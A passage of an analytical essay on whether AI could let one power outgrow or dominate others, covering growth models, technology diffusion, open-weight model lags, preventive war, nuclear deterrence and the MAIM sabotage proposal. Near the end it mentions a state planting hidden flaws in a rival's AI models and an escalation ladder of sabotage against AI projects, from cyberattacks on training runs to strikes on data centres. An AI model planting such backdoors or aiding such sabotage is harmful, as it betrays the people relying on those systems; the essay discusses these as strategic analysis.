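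"Survival of the Weakest: Why the West Rules" proves that only three arrangements can be stochastically stable in its model of conflict between societies. Weak outsiders lead to an extractive hegemony. Strong outsiders lead to a balance of power, which is extractive if fortifications are strong and can be inclusive if they are weak.

The inclusive balance is surprising, since extractive societies are more likely to win a direct contest. It survives because the commercial elite is in charge and gains nothing by conquering land or holding on to it, as the military elite would collect the payments. Inclusive empires also collapse quickly because the conquered commercial elite is keen to escape a payment of 1. Weak fortifications help the balance survive because defence then depends on effort, and a commercial elite with a lot to lose will make that effort.

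An inclusive balance can be stable, however, only if the society is quite inclusive. If τ is above about 0.38, the commercial elite has too little to defend, and the balance is never stable. If τ is 0.3, the balance can be stable only when φ is below about 0.28. That limit rises to about two-thirds if τ is 0.1.

### How well the theory fits history

To test the theory, Levine and Modica divided the history of India, China and Europe from about 200 BC to the nineteenth century into 15 periods. They classified outsiders mainly by population, and classified fortifications by how well they withstood sieges. They then compared the arrangement expected under the theory with what happened.

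| Outsiders | Fortifications | Expected arrangement | Periods | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Strong or weak | Extractive hegemony | 4 | 4 |
| Strong | Strong | Extractive balance | 9 | 8 |
| Strong | Weak | Inclusive balance | 2 | 2 |

The theory failed in one case, China under the Sui and Tang dynasties from 589 to 906, when a hegemon ruled despite strong outsiders. The statistical model assumes that history follows the theory with a certain probability and is otherwise a random draw. The estimate of that probability was 0.91, with a standard error of 0.08, and values from 0.60 to 0.99 could not be ruled out.

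This is a good fit, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Guessing an extractive balance every time would have been right in 8 of the 15 periods. The evidence for an inclusive balance comes from only two cases, Song China and Renaissance Europe. Levine and Modica also classified the periods themselves and designed the theory to explain why these regions differed. They acknowledged that population figures for the outlying areas are poor. When they reclassified the most doubtful cases in the way least favourable to the theory, it matched 12 periods and the estimate fell to 0.67, with values as low as 0.21 still possible.

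### A world with nobody outside it

No power stands outside today's global system to rescue the weaker side, as England once did. Taken literally, the theory then points to an extractive hegemony. Entrenched powers would resemble its extractive societies, since merchants and taxpayers would have no say in war. Between two extractive societies, a military elite gains as much from conquering a neighbour as an occupied elite gains from a successful revolt, and the defenders lose the same amount in each case. These incentives cancel out, so whether hegemony or balance lasts longer depends only on whether conquest or revolt has the higher base chance of success.

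Levine and Modica do not apply their model to the world after the sixteenth century. European states became strong outsiders to the rest of the world, with safe bases at home and profitable empires abroad. They had no particular reason to prevent hegemony elsewhere, and in the nineteenth century they fought to preserve it in China. Applying the theory to the twenty-first century goes beyond what Levine and Modica claim.

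Nuclear weapons complicate the theory further, because a nuclear power can interfere elsewhere and is very hard to conquer. This makes it an outsider to every region without such weapons. The 2021 chapter treats the United States and Russia this way in relation to the Middle East. Outside intervention can keep small states alive, though it often leads to a long war. In Korea, American-led forces reversed a near-victory by the North in 1950, and China then entered and prevented a victory by the South. Levine and Modica found that modern wars without outside intervention tended to end within four or five years, while those with it could last for decades.

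Nuclear deterrence protects the nuclear powers from one another, as the Himalayas protected India and China. As long as deterrence holds, the theory gives no reason to expect a hegemon. Great powers might still compete over the rest of the world, but they would do so as rival outsiders, which tends to preserve a balance. The present seems closer to this situation than to a world without outsiders.

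Entrenchment matters more if deterrence ever fails. In these models a hegemony is not permanent, because the conquered can revolt. Levine and Modica expect a hegemon to survive many revolts and then fall suddenly during a period of weakness. China's Qing dynasty, for example, put down repeated rebellions from 1839 to 1910, then fell in less than a year. An entrenched hegemon would be far less exposed to such revolts, and its automated officials would keep working through a recession.

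If revolt became impossible, a balance of power could still break down into hegemony, but hegemony would be permanent. The question would then be whether hegemony ever happens, rather than which arrangement lasts longer. If one power had a 0.1% chance each year of subduing all the others, the balance would have a 90% chance of lasting a century, a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, and less than a 0.01% chance of lasting ten thousand. It could last forever only if the yearly chance fell towards zero quickly enough, which would require deterrence that kept improving or an agreement that ruled conquest out.

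AI might also change the motives behind the wars in these models. In Levine and Modica's work, wars begin when an elite expects to profit. A ruler with an automated army has no generals to reward with conquered land, and so could be content with what it has. But rival states would be the main remaining threat to its rule, which gives it another reason for conquest. In the 2021 chapter, societies that only defended themselves did not last, because rivals took their land piece by piece. One expansionist power might therefore be enough to upset a world of contented ones, unless the others could deter each small seizure of land.

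## Could one power outgrow all the others?

A balance of power can also end without a war if one state's economy grows faster than the others for long enough. The ratio between the sizes of two economies grows at the difference between their growth rates. A difference of 2 points, such as 4% a year against 2%, doubles the ratio in about 35 years, and a difference of 20 points doubles it in about three and a half. Between 1980 and 2010, China's economy grew by about 10% a year and the American economy by a little under 3%, so China's economic size relative to the United States doubled roughly every ten years.

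Robert Gilpin argued in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) that international orders usually break down because states grow at different rates. The strongest states set the rules to suit themselves, but other states then grow faster, and the rules stop matching the distribution of power. In most past cases, a great war resolved the mismatch. Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987) traced this process from about 1500 and added that leading states often hastened their own decline by spending too much on armies and distant commitments.

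In both accounts, growth mostly works against the leading state, because its techniques spread to others and newcomers without its military burdens catch up. The great powers change, but the world remains divided. AI might reverse this effect, so that growth puts the leader out of everyone's reach.

### Growth that rises with size

Tom Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) sets out the argument in detail. It covers only the economics, not whether others would use force to stop a country that was pulling far ahead.

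At present, an economy cannot manufacture workers. A richer country can build more machines, but extra machines add less and less without more people to run them. Once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work, a country can spend its output on more of them, and they in turn produce more output. The growth rate then rises as the economy expands, which is called superexponential growth. Davidson illustrates it with the formula

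*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is time and *k* is the strength of the feedback. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

The table shows three powers that start with 30, 20 and 10 units of output and do not trade with or learn from one another. With *k* at 0.001, the leader initially grows at 3% a year.

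| Year | Leader | Second power | Third power | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | 43 | 25 | 11 | 54% |
| 20 | 75 | 33 | 13 | 62% |
| 30 | 300 | 50 | 14 | 82% |
| 33 | 3,000 | 59 | 15 | 98% |

The leader outgrows the others only because it started larger. For twenty years its share rises slowly enough to look like ordinary uneven growth, and most of the increase comes in the last few years.

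The formula gives infinite output shortly after year 33, so it must fail before then. The result depends heavily on how fast growth gets before it stops speeding up. In this example, the second power reaches any given size almost 17 years after the leader, and the leader spends those years growing at the maximum rate. If that maximum is 10% a year, the leader ends up about five times as large as the second power. If it is 35%, which doubles output every two years, the leader ends up about 340 times as large. Davidson likewise thinks output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly everything.

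### The case for modest growth

Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much. Their view has some historical support, since American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for roughly 150 years, and neither electricity nor computers raised that rate for long. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity across the American economy by less than 1% in total over ten years. But he counted only the tasks that AI seemed likely to take over within the decade, so his estimate has little bearing on AI that can do nearly all work.

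The better argument is that bottlenecks limit growth. Suppose a product takes ten hours of work and AI learns to do nine of them instantly. Output per worker rises tenfold, then stops rising until someone speeds up the remaining hour of work. Economists such as Charles Jones expect such weak links to hold back growth for a long time, even if AI becomes extremely good at most tasks.

The superexponential argument depends on AI and robots doing all ten hours. Even then, mines, power stations and factories would take time to build. Davidson estimated that the stock of physical capital would double about once a year after AGI, which is slow compared with software but far faster than any economy has grown.

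The economists' doubts are mostly about whether AI will replace people in all the necessary work. If people still have to do an important part of it, growth rates among the great powers would probably differ by no more than the few percentage points that Gilpin and Kennedy wrote about, and the leader would need decades to get far ahead. But a state whose rulers had automated the army, police and officials would probably have automated much of its economy too. Fast growth is therefore more likely if we assume entrenchment, although a state that can automate its police may not be able to automate work such as mining.

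### Trade and the halfway mark

The three powers in the table did not trade. If the second and third traded freely, they would act more like a single economy of 30 units, as large as the leader, and would grow just as fast. In Davidson's version of the argument, bigger trading blocs grow faster, so a country can outgrow the rest only if it starts with more than half of world output. The theory of Niou and colleagues had the same threshold, since a state with more than half of all resources could defeat all the others combined.

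No country is near that mark. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could form a bloc three times its size. Davidson thinks a lead in AI might be enough to close the gap. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would put the United States at about 70%. A share of a quarter cannot rise eightfold, so the comparison has to apply to the ratio of US output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3. The precedent is only partly encouraging for a would-be hegemon, because Britain began from a small share, and Germany and the United States later copied its techniques and overtook it.

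A bloc could cross the halfway mark much sooner. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, and Davidson thinks the most likely way for anyone to outgrow the world is for such a group to extend today's export controls on AI chips to shut out authoritarian countries. Members might be wary of starting, though, because a majority of them could later shut out the rest in the same way.

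Trade among the weaker powers serves the same purpose as alliances in balance-of-power theory. It also has the same weakness, since each power may prefer a private deal with the leader. Entrenched rulers might also trade less than economists would advise because they fear depending on a rival's machines.

### Can any power go it alone?

A leader that has passed the halfway mark could still need its rivals, because no country makes everything. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines TSMC needs to print the most advanced chips. A country that stopped trading would have to rediscover what such companies know.

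Davidson argues that a leader growing very fast could quickly recover the output it lost by cutting off trade. Suppose a sudden break in trade cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have more than half of the total, and it would recover in about 19 months if its output doubled every year, or in about 11 days if it doubled every week. At today's growth of around 2.5% a year, recovery would take more than 40 years. A credible threat to cut trade might be enough, because other countries would accept terms that let the leader keep pulling ahead. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output never fell.

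The weak point in this answer is its assumption that everyone loses equally. A leader in AI software with few factories might lose more than the countries that supplied it. The threat would also be less convincing early in the process, when growth was still slow and the leader still needed foreign machines to build its own. Suppliers could foresee the threat becoming more convincing, and they would have the most leverage in that early period.

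### The advantage of copying

Davidson finds technological diffusion the hardest objection to answer. A follower can copy, buy or steal technology that the leader had to invent, or hire people who understand it. Japan, South Korea and China all grew much faster than the United States for decades while adopting existing techniques. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, built on training methods developed by American companies. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how performance rose with computing power, made similar systems easier to reproduce.

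A leading country would also find it expensive to keep its techniques to itself. AI systems can supply thinking, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are in other countries. American companies, for example, could earn a great deal by selling AI services to German manufacturers. The AI systems would tell German workers how to build better robots, and each generation of robots would build the next in Germany. If several American companies competed for the business, the manufacturers might keep most of the profit. A government that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would have to forbid many of these sales, make its own country poorer in the short run and lose customers to foreign AI companies.

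Davidson doubts that the United States, as it is now, would make that effort, partly because its companies compete with each other and partly because many Americans would dislike it. He thinks a group that had seized power in a coup would be much more likely to. It could use obedient AI to run the government and the economy, and then block any trade that helped a rival catch up. An entrenched ruler would be in the same position, so entrenchment would remove one of the main obstacles to outgrowing the rest of the world.

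An entrenched ruler who forbade foreign sales would still lose the revenue from those sales and the raw materials it could buy. An entrenched ruler whose country was behind could overrule anyone at home who stood to lose from copying the leader, but might hesitate to give up trusted AI systems.

A single company might find it easier than a country to refuse unhelpful trades. Davidson imagines a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, compared with roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If its capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. He considers this unlikely, because the company's own government would have to let it grow that fast.

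### How far a follower falls behind

Copying has kept followers close in the past, but a simple model from the 1960s shows why it might fail to do so when growth is very fast. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, tried to explain how long new techniques take to reach farms and firms. They thought educated managers adopt techniques sooner, and cited American farmers as evidence. The same equations can describe a country that only copies.

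Let *T* be the leader's level of technology, growing at a steady rate *g*, and let *A* be the follower's. The follower closes the gap at rate *d*, so that *A* rises by *d*(*T* − *A*) per year. The follower's relative level, *r* = *A*/*T*, then changes by

*d* − (*g* + *d*)*r*

per year. When *r* is large this is negative, and when *r* is small it is positive, so the follower settles where the expression equals zero, at *r* = *d*/(*g* + *d*).

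Nelson and Phelps also described a simpler model in which the follower always uses the technology that the leader had a fixed time earlier. The table compares the follower's final level in the two models. The rates compound continuously, so a rate of 100% means doubling about every eight months.

| Leader's growth per year | Follower closes the gap at 10% a year | Follower stays six months behind |
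|---|---|---|
| 2% | 83% | 99% |
| 10% | 50% | 95% |
| 100% | 9% | 61% |
| 1,000% | 1% | Less than 1% |

A follower that copies slowly ends up at 83% of the leader's level if growth is 2%, but at 9% if growth is 100%. At 100% growth, if it started equal to the leader, it would fall to 39% after one year and 12% after three. Even a follower that was never more than six months behind would fall to about three-fifths of the leader's level.

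In both models, however, the follower eventually grows as fast as the leader, because a wider gap leaves more to copy. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) examines a version in which this isn't guaranteed. Followers also invent things, and copying gets harder when the leader is very far ahead. The follower's final level, as a share of the leader's, is then 1 − *x*/*d*, where *x* is how much faster the leader would grow than the follower if each relied only on its own inventions. With *d* at 10% and *x* at 2 points, the follower settles at 80%. If *x* is above 10 points, its share shrinks towards zero.

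Their data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 fitted this harsher version better. By their estimate, 27 countries had too little schooling in 1960 to keep up with the United States, and 22 of those did fall further behind in productivity. This is weaker support than it seems, because they estimated the schooling threshold from the same 35 years of data. By 1995 only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below the threshold, so no great power would fall below it. But if AI does the inventing, the ability to learn from the leader may depend on having good AI, and a power that many of today's measures class as advanced might not have good enough AI.

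### Secrecy after automation

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, replied to Davidson that the spread of ideas would probably not help lagging countries keep up, because ideas leak only as fast as human engineers, journalists and spies can work. If a country's AI systems were making progress a hundred times faster than normal, a rival's engineers would still need months to take apart a new product and learn how to make it, and by then it would be obsolete.

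Kokotajlo also thought that fewer secrets would get out. Hundreds of people at an AI company now know things that a rival would pay for. If AI systems did all the research, no person would need to know these secrets, and no human spy could join the staff. The leader could presumably prevent leaks from its AI systems more easily than leaks from a whole industry, and better AI would make the leader harder to hack.

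Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but thought they had never spread technology as much as selling products and publishing results had. He also asked why AI would speed up invention a hundredfold but copying by less, when a copier starts with more clues. Davidson had been imagining followers whose AI was nearly as good as the leader's, while Kokotajlo had been imagining followers with no AI that could compete. Kokotajlo accepted that diffusion would be almost a hundred times faster if the followers had equally capable AI workers.

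The disagreement can be stated fairly exactly with the formula *d*/(*g* + *d*), where *g* is the leader's growth rate and *d* is the rate of copying. The follower's level relative to the leader's depends only on the ratio between these two rates. Suppose the leader's growth rises from 2% to 200% a year. If copying stays at its old rate of 10%, the follower drops from 83% of the leader's level to 5%. If the follower's weaker AI makes copying ten times faster, the follower ends up at 33%. If copying speeds up a hundredfold, as the leader's growth does, the follower stays at 83%.

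That makes the timing of the lead matter a great deal. Kokotajlo thought a follower six months behind at the fastest stage might have AI still worse than the best human researchers. Davidson expected the burst of software progress to run into limits, after which the followers would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If building robots and factories then took many years, the followers would have time to recover. Kokotajlo expected the software and industrial stages to overlap, so the leader would already own most of the useful factories by the time the others caught up in software.

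Kokotajlo suggested that even Israel could outgrow the world with a six-month lead, but he then partly took this back because a United States with more than ten times as much computing power would catch up quickly. A lead of a few months therefore seems much less valuable to a small country than to one that also has most of the chips. Davidson thought ASML could refuse a bad offer, wait six months and deal with the runner-up, while Kokotajlo thought a company with far superior AI could buy ASML, hack it, or hire away its suppliers and staff.

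Kokotajlo's argument is persuasive about secrets, especially those of entrenched states, which would have few officials left to defect. It is less persuasive about the physical economy, because a country cannot hide robots that it sells or uses abroad, and no one has yet measured how fast capable AI can copy a machine from a working example. A country could protect its most useful machines by keeping them at home, but it would give up the trade discussed above.

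### How large the gaps are now

The best current measure of how well followers keep up is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind closed ones. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates how long before each open model's release a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no stronger open model had appeared. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

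The lag varies with the test. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on general capability since January 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, Barry found that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 was 6–7 months behind on hacking and other cybersecurity skills. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4–6 months on those with public questions and 8–10 months on those with private ones. This suggests that some open models do better on familiar tests than they would on new work.

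There is no sign that the lag has been growing steadily. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the cybersecurity lag was 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. By Raschka's count, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026.

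The lag is also short compared with the gap in computing power. Since 2022 the United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that quarterly additions to the world's capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate a sevenfold increase takes about two years, but Chinese models are only months behind. This is partly because several American companies divide their country's chips and use many of them to serve customers, and probably also because Chinese developers use their chips efficiently and learn a great deal from American work.

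A developer can learn from a stronger model through distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger one's answers. American companies tightened their defences against this during 2026. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) argued in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, released after this tightening, shows that Chinese progress does not depend on distillation alone. One model is weak evidence, and nobody outside Moonshot AI knows how it was trained.

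These figures are seriously limited because they compare only models that the public can use, and Raschka noted that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a leader stopped releasing its best models, a follower could no longer learn from their answers, and outsiders could no longer measure the gap.

If the leader speeds up, a constant lag in months also becomes a wider gap in ability. There is evidence that this has begun. METR, an independent evaluator, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the pace of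 March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At double the pace, a four-month lag equals eight months of the earlier progress.

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance with research. The superexponential argument needs this feedback, which has appeared in software but not yet in the wider economy. The estimated acceleration could be as low as 1.1 times or as high as 2.9, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other developers. The difference may mean that Anthropic is pulling ahead of other developers, but METR also considered that the company's earlier scores might have been understated, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that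 Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. The company evidently thinks that publication is an important channel of diffusion and is trying to close it.

So far, followers have stayed roughly the same length of time behind the leaders even as the leaders have accelerated, which fits Davidson's expectations better than Kokotajlo's. But over this period AI has helped human researchers rather than replaced them, and leading companies have sold access to most of their best work. Kokotajlo's argument is about what happens when both conditions end.

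### Resources beyond Earth

A country that outgrew the rest of the world on Earth might lead only temporarily. Technology presumably has limits, and once the leader reaches them, others can catch up by copying. Davidson points out that a country could make its lead permanent by using it to claim something others cannot copy. The best example is space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that had 90% of world output for a few decades and claimed 90% of the solar system's resources in that time would keep its advantage after everyone had the same technology.

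It is less clear that a race into space would make a modest lead larger. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, especially if the others saw what was at stake. The outcome depends on how fast machines in space could build copies of themselves. Suppose two powers expand at the same rate until nothing is left to claim, and one starts six months earlier. If their machines double once a year, the first to start gets about 59% of the resources. If they double once a month, it gets more than 98%.

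The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim the Moon or other celestial bodies, but it has no enforcement body, and entrenched rulers would face no voters or courts at home that might press them to comply. Rivals would have to enforce it themselves. They could do so fairly easily at first, since early mines and solar collectors would be few and fragile, but not once the leader's machines had multiplied beyond their reach. Davidson considers that a leader might avoid a confrontation by credibly promising to respect other countries' sovereignty on Earth. The leader would have to keep that promise even after it had thousands of times more energy than everyone it had made the promise to.

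## Would a power that is falling behind accept it?

A power that expects to be left far behind has a reason to start a war now, before it becomes weaker. This is called a preventive war. In 1914, for example, some German generals wanted war with Russia before it finished rearming, which they expected by 1917.

War is wasteful, though, so it is not obvious why the two sides would not settle. James Fearon raised this question in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose two equally strong powers dispute something worth 100, and a war would destroy a tenth of it. Each can expect 45 from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gave each more than 45. Fearon argued that rational states miss such bargains mainly for two reasons. They may bluff about their strength and so disagree about who would win, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain, which is called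 the commitment problem. A state that will grow stronger cannot bind itself not to demand more later, because no higher authority would enforce its promise. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that a large, rapid shift in power can cause war even when each side knows exactly how strong the other is.

### When a declining power fights

A model with two stages, before and after the shift, shows when this happens. Let *p*₁ be the declining power's chance of winning a war now and *p*₂ its chance later. Let *c* be the share of everything that war destroys, and *B* the weight the declining power gives to the time after the shift, compared with the present. The winner takes whatever is left. The declining power fights if

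*p*₁(1 + *B*)(1 − *c*) > 1 + *Bp*₂(1 − *c*).

The left side is what the declining power can expect from fighting now, and the right side is the best peace the rising power can offer. The rising power can hand over everything in dispute today, which is worth 1, but later it will concede only what the declining power could win by fighting then. The table assumes that the declining power's chance of winning falls from 50% to 10%.

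| Weight of the future (*B*) | Share destroyed (*c*) | Value of fighting now | Value of the best peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.90 | 1.09 | Peace |
| 10 | 10% | 4.95 | 1.90 | War |
| 10 | 90% | 0.55 | 1.10 | Peace |
| 99 | 90% | 5.00 | 1.99 | War |

Rulers who expect to rule forever give the future more weight, which makes war more likely. For a ruler who values every year in power equally and expects the shift to take one year, *B* is 1 if the chance of losing power each year is 50%, about 10 if it is 9%, and 99 if it is 1%. Patience usually helps rivals cooperate because each can punish the other later for cheating, but here it makes war more likely because the declining power will be too weak to punish anyone.

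Nuclear weapons have the opposite effect because they raise *c*. In this example, only a ruler with a *B* above about 24 would start a war that destroyed nine-tenths of everything, and no ruler would start one that destroyed everything. If the shift took five years instead of one, the ruler with a 1% yearly risk would have a *B* of about 19 and would keep the peace.

AI could make the destruction of war matter less. An automated economy that doubled every year would recover from a 90% loss in a little over three years, and a ruler who did not need workers might care less about casualties. But in a world of several great powers, three years of rebuilding would leave both sides far behind any power that had stayed out, which would give them a reason for peace that a two-power world lacks.

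The rising power might also find a way to bind itself. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, of the think tank IAPS, discussed how the United States might reassure China before developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The United States could train its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a replacement without that rule. Delaney doubted that it would accept such tight limits. An entrenched ruler might be even less willing, since a system that could refuse orders to overthrow a foreign government might also refuse orders at home.

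### What leaders would have to believe

Leaders act on the odds they believe in. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by the political scientists Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, examines which beliefs about AGI would make war tempting. Clark (2025) quotes its finding in *Import AI 430* that the danger is greatest if leaders think AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's lead to last. In the formula, these beliefs mean a low *p*₂ that arrives soon and matters for a long time. Clark concluded that telling leaders how powerful AI may become could itself make an attack more likely.

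History gives some reason to expect restraint between nuclear powers. In 1963 the United States considered attacking China's nuclear facilities and sounded out Moscow about it, but it did not attack, and China tested a bomb the following year. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung considered whether a state would attack a rival to stop its AI programme. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not stop the programme, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and they thought a state might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving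 itself at great speed. They also thought that a race would make war over Taiwan more likely, since so many advanced chips come from there.

### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

All of this assumes that nuclear weapons would still deter an attack. Deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, meaning that enough weapons survive an attack to devastate the attacker. A power with much better AI might find its rival's submarines and mobile launchers, disable the rival's command systems, or build an impenetrable missile defence.

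Fearon returned to the subject in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues that RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned. He argued that AGI would allow neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence, because an attacker could not rehearse under real conditions and the targeted state could take countermeasures. It could use decoys, move its weapons at random, keep command systems off outside networks, and deliver warheads by unexpected routes.

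If a country has 300 nuclear weapons and an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the attacker destroys them all only about 5% of the time. Even at 99.9% per weapon, at least one survives in about a quarter of attempts. Delaney thought that an attempt to block an entire arsenal might leave dozens of warheads usable.

But the chances might not be independent, because an attacker who corrupted the software controlling every weapon could disable them all at once. Entrenched powers would be particularly exposed to this if copies of one AI system ran their forces. Fearon's precautions would also work less well against a rival that had far outgrown everyone else. Decoys are cheap, but a power with hundreds of times its rival's output could afford an enormous number of interceptors. His case is therefore strong for a lead of a few years but weaker once the lead has compounded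 into a far larger economy.

Rendall and colleagues reported both positions without choosing between them. They added that fear for its deterrent alone might lead a state to shoot sooner in a crisis. Karl Mueller also distinguished strategic reality from perception in the RAND collection. Its editors noted that fear of a disarming strike could motivate preventive action even if such a strike were technically impossible.

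A power that is falling behind could respond by automating its retaliation. Rendall and colleagues pointed to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent, and warned that machine decisions might appeal most to weaker states. Such a system makes retaliation more certain, but it also removes the people who might catch an error, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm.

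### Sabotage instead of war

A power that is falling behind could also attack its rival's AI programme rather than the rival itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a system of deterrence based on this possibility, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Rivals would sabotage any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence, so no state would gain by making one. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds rather than on retaliating after an attack.

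Hendrycks and colleagues thought that great powers could already do this, and recommended making the threat more orderly. Hendrycks and Khoja defended the idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argued that states should agree on an escalation ladder, discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, let others verify what they are doing, and avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that would alarm rivals. Delaney listed possible steps on the ladder, starting with cyberattacks on training runs and deniable damage to power lines and cables. These were followed by assassinations of researchers, conventional missile strikes on data centres, and finally nuclear strikes, including explosions high in the atmosphere that would destroy electronics across a continent.

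A threat needs a red line, and critics doubt that AI offers one. Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, noted that nuclear deterrence has an unmistakable one, a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja proposed drawing the line where AI systems do all of a country's AI research without people. They added that vague lines can work, since the United States has threatened to answer a devastating cyberattack without ever specifying exactly how much damage would count. An early, minor act of sabotage could also show a rival that it had gone too far. These replies are reasonable, but a country can approach full automation by small steps, as the AI-assisted speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic shows.

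The saboteur also has to notice a rival's progress in time to stop it. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in his critique *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the final burst of progress might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections give it months or years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if inspections made them enforceable. They also relied on spies getting past AI companies' weak security. An entrenched power would be harder to watch if it had replaced its researchers with loyal AI or hidden its computing power.

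It might also be hard to do enough damage. A state could move its computers underground or spread training across many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, and that protecting them would take time the leader could not spare. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, one of three RAND researchers who had earlier criticised the idea called the threat not credible, because neither side has the means to carry it out without nuclear weapons. Delaney, however, thought China might plant hidden flaws in American models, or claim to have done so, and that the United States could not then trust them with military work.

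Even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter a state. The three RAND critics observed that a state that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that sabotage would still slow the attempt and expose the state's intentions. They blamed the risk of escalation on the race itself, since frightened states would consider attacking even without an announced threat. That is true, but it does not show that announcing the threat makes states safer. A government that had promised to act might feel obliged to respond to a false alarm.

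Delaney put rough odds on the whole sequence, taking the United States as the leader:

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose its regime or its great-power status if the United States alone has superintelligence | 70% |
| China then delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |
| All three | About 25% |

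Entrenchment might make sabotage more likely and make powers less willing to yield to it. Delaney expected the United States to back down partly because American voters would not want to risk nuclear war, but an entrenched ruler would not have to answer to voters. Such a ruler could also order sabotage without persuading a cautious bureaucracy.

Sabotaging the leader raises two problems that arise only when there are more than two powers. It helps every other power, so each is again tempted to free-ride, and it can put the runner-up in the lead. Russia, which has hardly any AI computing power, would gain little by crippling America's data centres if China then took the lead. Hendrycks and Khoja thought that countries with weak AI programmes might even prefer outright war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing from the leaders.

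If MAIM worked, it would help the multipolar order persist. It would do little to restrain rulers at home, since a regime could give up its bid for superintelligence and still keep its automated police.

RAND researchers have proposed relying on resilience instead. In the 2025 collection, Mueller described three ways to avert an attack on AI development: making it fail, threatening punishment, and making peace more rewarding. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) developed the first into a plan for the United States to toughen its AI industry and prepare defences against AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it down. This seems to conflict with Hendrycks and Khoja's warning against hardening, but the effect of hardening depends on who does it. Making a power that is behind harder to defeat raises its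 *p*₂ and gives it less reason to fight, whereas making the leader's data centres harder to sabotage may lead its rivals to conclude that they have to act soon.

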